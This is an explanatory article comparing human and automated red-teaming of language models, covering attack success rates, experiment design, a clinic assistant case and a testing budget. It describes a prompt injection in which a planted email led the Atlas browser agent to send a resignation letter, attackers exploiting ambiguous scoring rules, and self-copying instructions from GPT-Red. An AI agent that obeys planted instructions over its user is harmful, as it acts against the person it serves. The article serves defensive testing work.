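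OpenAI may have used different scenarios or a stricter rule for success. The 13% may also be an average over human attacks, not the share of scenarios that the crowd broke. The accompanying paper by Wallace and colleagues uses the term "average ASR" (attack success rate) for the comparison, which fits this reading. If so, OpenAI compared a typical human attack with the attack that GPT-Red selected after testing its drafts. GPT-Red may still be well ahead of the crowd, but the gap could be much smaller than 71 percentage points.

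The human testers also had less opportunity. GPT-5.1 received fewer attempts than any other model in the competition, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but it had trained against earlier OpenAI models, possibly including GPT-5.1, so it may already have learned how the target tends to respond.

Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of situations or types of attack that it would not generate.

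### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Target | Attackers | Budget | Unit of counting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3 8B with four defences | Up to three professionals in conversation; six automated single-message attacks | 30 minutes per person; standard settings for the programs | Harmful request | People 52–88%; programs combined 0–68% |
| Mulla and colleagues, 2025 | 30 challenges with various models | Users who chose to work by hand, automate or do both | Up to each user | User-challenge pair | Any automation 69.5%; manual 47.6% |
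| Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | Agents with various models and defences | Competition participants; one evolutionary search | Up to each participant; 800 queries for the search | Scenario (29) | Crowd 100%; best individual 75%; search 69% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.1 as an agent | Earlier competition participants; GPT-Red | Part of a public competition; repeated tests of drafts for GPT-Red | Scenario, according to the announcement | GPT-Red 84%; people 13% |

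### Why the results point in different directions

The size of the human group matters. Nasr and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they measured the crowd and its members on the same scenarios. The automated search was 31 percentage points behind the crowd but only about 6 behind the best individual. A large group can break almost every scenario even if each member rarely succeeds. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, if 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 95%.

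The same reasoning applies to an automated attacker that is run several times from scratch. If the search had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of three independent runs would succeed in 97% of them. If it was unable to break the other nine scenarios, more runs would not help. The published results don't show which is true, but repeating the search on the nine failures would.

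It is harder to tell how much the number of attempts contributed. Nasr and colleagues describe people as more efficient than the search, with the best participant needing as few as 50 queries. But they count the crowd as successful at a given query budget if any participant succeeded within it, so the budget appears to apply to each person. If 300 people each send 50 queries, the crowd sends 15,000 in total, compared with 800 for the search, which would be inefficient for a developer who pays by the query.

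A better test would use Crucible's logs to compare manual and automated users after the same number of prompts, for example after 20 and after 100. If automation's advantage disappeared, it would have come mainly from persistence. The comparison would leave out many manual users who gave up early, so it would also show how the two groups perform when both keep trying.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5, an ordinary model without GPT-Red's extra training, did about as well as the people in the Arena when it had to write one attack without testing it. It did much better when it could try drafts on the target and read the results. This gave it extra attempts as well as feedback, but OpenAI's experiment with equal numbers of queries, described earlier, shows that learning from each result helps in itself.

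The Arena's participants also saw the target's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack, so feedback doesn't explain the low human figure. Training explains part of GPT-Red's lead. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number of tests on the target, and it also tended to run more tests.

None of the studies isolates the effect of testers' skill. Li and colleagues used professionals, whereas the two competitions and Crucible were open to beginners. In the Arena, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a result for human testers in an open competition depends heavily on a small group. Crucible's data might help too, if enough users worked by hand on some challenges and automated others. Comparing each user's manual and automated attempts would remove differences in general ability, although users would still have chosen which challenges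 to automate.

The results might differ because some of the automated attackers are newer than others. The automated attacks in the 2024 study did much worse than the human testers, the 2025 search nearly matched the best individual human, and GPT-Red beat the human figure in 2026. OpenAI, which also built an automated attacker to test its Atlas browser, expects such attackers to improve whenever the models behind them do. This is plausible, since a better model should be better at planning an attack and understanding why the last one failed.

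But the targets, tasks and human attackers also changed between the studies, so the sequence doesn't measure progress. Crucible doesn't fully fit the sequence, because automated attackers were already outperforming humans there in 2024 and early 2025. GPT-Red's advantage over GPT-5.5 shows that specialised training can improve an attacker, but it doesn't show how much automated attackers in general have improved since 2024.

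A researcher could test this fairly easily by running a current automated attacker on the 2024 study's 240 requests, once with a single message and once with a conversation. Three of the study's four defences are open, and so is HarmBench. If the attacker matched the human results only with a conversation, the number of turns would explain much of the 2024 gap. If it matched them with a single message, the older attacks were probably just weak. The researcher could reuse the human results as long as the new attacks went through the same review.

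The best choice of method for an organisation can depend on cost as well as success rate, but the four studies don't give comparable costs for human and automated testing. Successful human jailbreaks in the 2024 study took an average of 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defence, not counting time spent on failed attempts. Training GPT-Red took a very large amount of computing power, but OpenAI can reuse it to test many models. If training an attacker cost $1 million, that would add $10,000 per test over 100 tests, but only $1 per test over a million.

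OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, were not a controlled comparison. Automated searches found new jailbreaks and outside companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria, but the difference may come from the budgets, the criteria or the state of the safeguards at the time.

### A fair experiment

A fair experiment would need four conditions to separate the effect of the attacker from the effect of the number of turns: people with one message, people with a conversation, programs with one message and programs with a conversation. The one-message limit should apply only to the final attack, and both sides should be able to test drafts beforehand. If only one side could, the experiment would partly measure the effect of feedback.

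Human and automated testers should attack the same version of the target, with the same settings and safeguards. The setting that lets a model reason before it answers can affect the result. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks on the open model Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning switched on and 35% with it switched off. The scenarios should be new to both groups and cover many tasks. An automated attacker that has trained against the target should be a separate entry, compared with people who have had time to practise on it.

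Organisers of future comparisons should test professionals and beginners separately. To find out whether automation helps people, they could give all testers the same training, then randomly assign some to work by hand and others to use automated tools. Random assignment would make the groups similar in skill on average, which was not possible on Crucible because users chose their own methods. The organisers could also include a program working without a person as a third condition.

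No single limit on attempts, time or money is fair to both human and automated testers. Suppose a human tester costs $60 an hour and makes 30 attempts in half an hour, while a program's attempts cost $0.05 each and take one second. With equal numbers of attempts, both get 30. With equal spending, the program gets 600, and with equal time it gets 1,800. A study's organisers should therefore record attempts, time and money for both sides and report how success rises with each. Companies with a strict limit on queries or spending could then find the comparison they need.

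The size of the team has to be equal as well. Suppose that m people attempt a scenario separately and s of them succeed. The chance that a randomly chosen team of k people includes at least one who succeeded is

team success = 1 − C(m − s, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from m. If 4 of 20 people succeed, one person has a 20% chance, but a team of five has a 72% chance. The organisers can run the program 20 times on the same scenario and do the same calculation, then average the results over all scenarios. This would compare one person with one run and five people with five runs, and nobody would have to set a whole crowd against a single search.

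Repeated runs are necessary even when the target stays the same. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which language models attacked the same conventional computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke into it in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%, but a single run of each could have ranked them in the wrong order. GPT-4o-mini also varied its attacks more, taking 98 different paths in 100 runs. Claude's measured completion rate was too low because the test software did not retry when the service was overloaded. Organisers should record such faults separately from failed attacks.

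The number of scenarios needed depends on how small a difference the organisers want to detect. According to the same study, 30 runs per attacker give about an 80% chance of detecting a large difference, equivalent to rates of 50% and 86%. Detecting the difference between 69% and 75% just as reliably would require about 880 independent scenarios per side. Having both sides attempt the same scenarios can reduce that number, because differences in difficulty then matter less.

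The judge should not know whether an attack came from a person or a program. For leaks, a search for planted codes works equally well for both. The organisers should publish their rules for success before the test starts and rerun any successful attacks. An independent organiser would make the next comparison more convincing. Scale AI, where Li and most of the co-authors worked, sells human red-teaming, and its study's results favoured people. The results of OpenAI's study favoured the attacker it had built. This doesn't show that either company biased its results.

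Finally, the experiment should include a part without assigned goals. In all four studies, the attackers knew their goals, so the results can't show who is better at noticing a failure nobody had thought to look for. Chouldechova and colleagues consider manual testing critical for finding new kinds of attack. To test that view, the organisers could give people and programs the same application and the same budget, then ask them to report anything that seems wrong. Specialists would remove duplicates and false alarms without knowing who had sent each report, then count the remaining failures.

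## How human and automated testing are combined

Developers tend to use people and automated attackers at different stages of testing. People decide what counts as harm and notice new kinds of failure. For each new failure, a program writes many variants of the input that caused it and measures how often the failure occurs. People then check the results that an automated judge may have got wrong. Developers repair the fault, and the program repeats the test on every later version. People also continue to explore the repaired system, because it can still fail in ways nobody has thought of.

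An automated attacker needs a goal and a way to score its attempts, and someone who has already seen a failure can supply both.

### One finding from the clinic

Suppose a tester is exploring the clinic's booking assistant without an assigned goal. Logged in as one fake patient, she asks it to move another fake patient's appointment, and it replies that it can't discuss other patients. When she repeats the request with a made-up name, it replies that it can't find that person. Neither reply contains a planted code, so the automated check records no leak. But anyone who compares the two replies can work out whether a neighbour attends the clinic, which is sensitive in itself if the clinic treats addiction.

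The clinic's staff agree that this is a failure and write a rule that a reply must not reveal whether a named person is a patient. A language model writes 20 versions of the request. A program sends each version with the names of 150 fake patients and 150 invented people who have no records, which makes 6,000 questions. At one per second, this takes 100 minutes. Another model judges whether each reply suggests that the person is a patient.

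Suppose that 80% of the replies about patients suggest this, compared with 2% of the replies about other people. An outsider who thought there was a 10% chance that a neighbour was a patient, and who then received such a reply, could calculate

P(patient | reply) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 82%

The judge marks some replies as uncertain, such as "I can only help with your own appointments." The staff read these and a sample of the replies it marked as certain. They decide that the sentence about appointments is harmless if the assistant uses it equally often for patients and strangers. The program can count its uses for each group.

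Nearly all the leaks come from requests to move or cancel an appointment, because these make the assistant search the records. The search tool returns "access denied" if another patient's record exists and "no results" if not, and the model's replies reveal which it was. The developers change the tool to return "no results" in both cases. The testers check the tool directly with all 300 names, then repeat the 6,000 questions to see whether the two rates now match. The program reruns this test whenever the model, the system prompt or the search tool changes. Meanwhile, the tester looks for other signs of a hidden record, such as a longer delay before the reply.

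### How OpenAI passes work between people and programs

OpenAI gives GPT-Red, its automated attacker, an attack that people devised and asks it to find all the variations, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues report that a few examples or general advice on strategy are enough to steer GPT-Red. They base this on reading its attacks and give no measurements, but their observation suggests that a person with an idea does not have to write out each attack.

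People are still useful for checking results, because automated attackers exploit unclear rules. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the system prompt forbade "Unicode emojis, symbols, or pictograms". The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program would count the Chinese characters as a violation. Whether they break the rule depends on what its writer meant. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit such borderline cases. Automated judges also make plain mistakes. When OpenAI reran human-written attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena on GPT-5.6, the automatic scoring recorded one success, but a person who inspected it found that the attack had failed.

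Retesting is easier to automate. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that over 90% of a set of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked against GPT-5, released in August 2025, but fewer than 23% worked against GPT-5.6. Developers can use the attacks that still work to decide what to repair next.

### The Atlas browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a prompt injection attack that a program discovered. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user.

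OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker to target the browser agent in Atlas. Like GPT-Red, the attacker could test drafts before submitting a final attack. A simulator ran the agent on each draft and returned the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI does not show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker had information that an outside attacker would lack. The company hopes this advantage will help it find weaknesses before outsiders do.

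In one attack, the program planted an email instructing the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email while working on the task and sent the resignation letter instead. The program could also steer the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated attacks caused only simple failures, such as a single unintended tool call.

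The automated attacker used some strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. This is good evidence that a program can find attacks people have missed. However, OpenAI doesn't report the size of the human campaign or whether people found strategies that the program missed, so we can't tell from this case which was better overall.

In response, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against these attacks, prioritizing those that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model. Records of successful attacks can reveal gaps in monitoring or in the agent's instructions, as well as in the model. When OpenAI observes a real attack, it can have its own attacker imitate the technique and then follow the same process.

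OpenAI calls this process a "rapid response loop" but does not give the date of the discovery, the number of days until the repair, or success rates from before and after the update. A repair reached users, but readers cannot tell how quickly it arrived or how well it worked. OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and it advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, give it specific instructions and check its confirmation requests carefully.

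### Competitions as a source of new attacks

Developers can get new human attacks from recurring public competitions such as the Arena. Reflection AI lists Arena rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Repeated rounds are useful because developers may train their models on old attacks, and new participants can adapt to the current models.

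Gray Swan, the company that runs the competition, also trained its automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from its competitions. Shade can therefore test many other models with a method that one participant invented.

Reflection AI used both kinds of testing on Beam, its first open model:

| Test | Attackers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Shade | Gray Swan's program | Up to 200 attempts per scenario |
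| Outside red-teaming | People working through two companies, Handshake and Mercor | 1,500 hours |
| Internal red-teaming | Staff, with automated attackers for some kinds of harm | More than 2,000 attempts over 96 hours |
| The Arena and a three-week bug bounty | Members of the public | Not stated |

The 1,500 hours of outside testing covered 13 kinds of harm, an average of about 115 hours each. Reflection AI used failures from earlier rounds to train the model. Its safety staff also manually reviewed the policy violations that an internal automated attacker had elicited.

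Tests of Beam show why a developer needs to test with more than a fixed attack. In Reflection AI's own tests, one fixed prompt injection succeeded in 3.1% of runs on one set of agent tasks and 3.6% on another. A short warning in the agent's instructions lowered these rates to 0.3% and 0%. Shade's prompt injections also rarely succeeded, but it found a working attack in most scenarios. Not all of this difference comes from Shade's ability to adapt, because it also made many attempts per scenario and attacked Beam in different agent software. In biology and chemistry, it found a working attack in fewer than half of the scenarios.

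An automated attacker can also work better against some models than others. Gray Swan had trained Shade's prompt injection attacks against Claude models, so Reflection AI advises caution in comparing models. Human testers could help find weaknesses specific to Beam. But Reflection AI reports only how long the outside testers worked, not which failures they found that Shade had missed, so readers can't tell how much the testers added.

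Other developers still use human testers. OpenAI combined automated searches for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra with attacks by four outside companies, and Anthropic paid outside testers to attack its filters.

### Giving an automated attacker a persona

Human testers' backgrounds can affect what they look for. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce some of this variety by giving an automated attacker descriptions of invented people. They added their method to RainbowPlus, a program that rewrites harmful requests by combining a subject with a style of attack, such as misspelling.

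The researchers wrote four personas. Two were "experts", a political strategist and a historical revisionist, and two were ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. In other tests, a language model invented a persona to suit each request. Each method produced 2,000 prompts. The variety score is higher when the prompts share fewer words:

| Method | Successful attempts | Variety |
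|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 11% | 0.61 |
| With the political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| With the historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| With the stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| With the yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| With generated experts | 23% | 0.62 |
| With generated users | 15% | 0.67 |
| Generated experts, without RainbowPlus | 16% | 0.63 |
| Generated users, without RainbowPlus | 8% | 0.66 |

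Generated experts offer the best compromise because they doubled the success rate without reducing variety. The historical revisionist did even better, but Deng and colleagues think this was probably because the persona moved requests into the past, a trick that RainbowPlus already used. Historical settings also seem to explain some of the stay-at-home mother's success, since six of the ten terms most typical of that persona's successful prompts referred to settings such as the 1920s and the Great Depression.

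GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote the attacks, answered them and judged the answers, so the gains may not apply to other models, and human judges might not confirm them. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that the personas could be fairly stereotypical. They did not design the method to reproduce what real people with these backgrounds would do, and did not test it with practitioners. The results support using personas to vary an automated attack, but they don't show that using a yoga instructor persona uncovers the same harms that a real yoga instructor would notice.

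### Helping people direct automation

A different approach keeps a person in charge and automates the laborious parts. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) first interviewed five people who build applications on language models. One said that human review was practical only about once a month. Another described three developers who tried about 100 queries in an hour or two and settled on a system prompt if the results looked good.

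Lee and Kahng then built a tool that follows much the same cycle as the clinic. It generates difficult inputs and shows the user how the model responds. The user marks a failure and explains what is wrong, and the tool writes three similar cases to test whether the explanation applies more widely. It then suggests a change to the model's instructions and reruns every saved case. An automated judge gives the first verdicts, which the user can correct.

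Sixteen university students wrote instructions for a model that moderates online comments, using both the tool and a simpler version without these aids for up to ten minutes each. With the full tool, they built test sets of 14.2 examples on average, compared with 7.9 with the simpler version, and marked 51.9% of the examples as failures at least once, compared with 26.7%. On 20 new comments, the model's decisions also matched the students' own more closely when it followed the final instructions written with the full tool, with an average F1 score of 0.69 compared with 0.56.

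These gains are useful, but the simpler version had no generated examples or suggested changes, so the experiment compares manual work with assisted work and does not show what people add to automation. A separate simulation by Lee and Kahng gives better evidence about the explanations and similar cases. Simulated users applied fixed rules to the comments. One round of the full process raised the model's agreement with those rules from 40.3% to 50.2%, while a version without explanations and similar cases raised it only to 42.8%. Neither experiment involved jailbreaks or leaks, so the tool might help less against a target with strong safeguards.

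### What people will still be needed for

The case for relying more on automation rests on scale and recent results. OpenAI argues in its announcement of GPT-Red that human exercises take a long time to design and run, and can't supply enough varied attacks for training. Automated attackers have also become better at finding new strategies. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that they often reused known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work, but a year later its Atlas attacker found new strategies that worked.

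Novelty is hard to establish, though. OpenAI said that GPT-Red discovered attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning. After MIT Technology Review reported this, a team unconnected to OpenAI told the magazine that it had devised a very similar attack around the same time. The team's attack was part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found its version before the team first published theirs. Even if that is true, people devised a very similar attack without GPT-Red's enormous training run.

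OpenAI has said fairly little about what still needs people. Wallace and colleagues accept that people may think of attacks that GPT-Red would not, and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is not great at attacks that require a conversation, which human attackers would find easy. But Wallace and colleagues don't claim that any of these attacks will always need a person, and OpenAI plans to train future versions on more of them, so people may keep this advantage only for a while.

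Recognising an unfamiliar harm is a different skill from finding a new way to cause a known one. The Atlas attacker only had to make the agent do something already known to be harmful, whereas the clinic's tester worked out that two polite refusals could together reveal a medical secret. A program might also learn to recognise unfamiliar harms. The self-copying instructions that GPT-Red produced, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, are perhaps the best evidence that automated attackers can expose such dangers.

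The need for judgement in context is a stronger reason to keep people involved. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* describes automation as useful when an exercise has clear limits, but notes that what counts as a failure or a harm is often subjective. It predicts that organisations will still need experts in the subject they are testing. Better automated judges could reduce the number of replies people have to read, but the clinic would still be responsible for deciding whether to treat a person's attendance as confidential.

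Independence is a weaker reason for using human attackers. Shade is a program run by an outside company, and a developer's own employees are human but not independent. Who chooses the goals, sees the results and can publish them matters more than whether the attacker is human. Outsiders can't use GPT-Red to check OpenAI's claims, but a government institute could run its own automated attacker.

Jessica Ji, a researcher at CSET, told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red's results look promising and that human expertise will still be very important. She also said it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed. The existing comparisons can't show this, because the human and automated testers both received their goals in advance.

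### Dividing a small budget

Suppose the clinic has $6,000 for testing, a tester's or employee's time costs $60 an hour, and each automated attempt costs $0.05. It might divide the money like this:

| Work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on harms and rules for failure | 10 hours | $600 |
| Open exploration by people | 40 hours | $2,400 |
| Automated attacks | 20,000 attempts | $1,000 |
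| Checking results and attacking the repairs | 20 hours | $1,200 |
| Two later retests | 5,000 attempts and 2.5 hours of checking each | $800 |

Three-quarters of the money pays for people's time. No study has established the best division, but a small organisation has good reason to spend this way on its first test, because it does not yet know what can go wrong in its application and an automated attacker would search only for failures the organisation has already named. The people exploring the application should include someone who works at the clinic, because a security specialist may not realise which details patients consider private.

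The 20,000 attempts are enough for five separate searches of 200 attempts in each of 20 scenarios. Longer searches would probably add little, since Nasr and colleagues found that most of their searches made little progress after 100 to 200 queries. The clinic should use an existing attacker, because training one would far exceed the whole budget.

The clinic should set aside money for retests at the start. Otherwise it may spend the whole budget finding faults and be unable to check whether the next model update has brought them back. For later versions, it can shift more of the budget to automation because the rules and test cases already exist. If it gives the assistant a new tool or a new group of users, it should pay for open exploration again, since the old tests will not cover failures the change makes possible.
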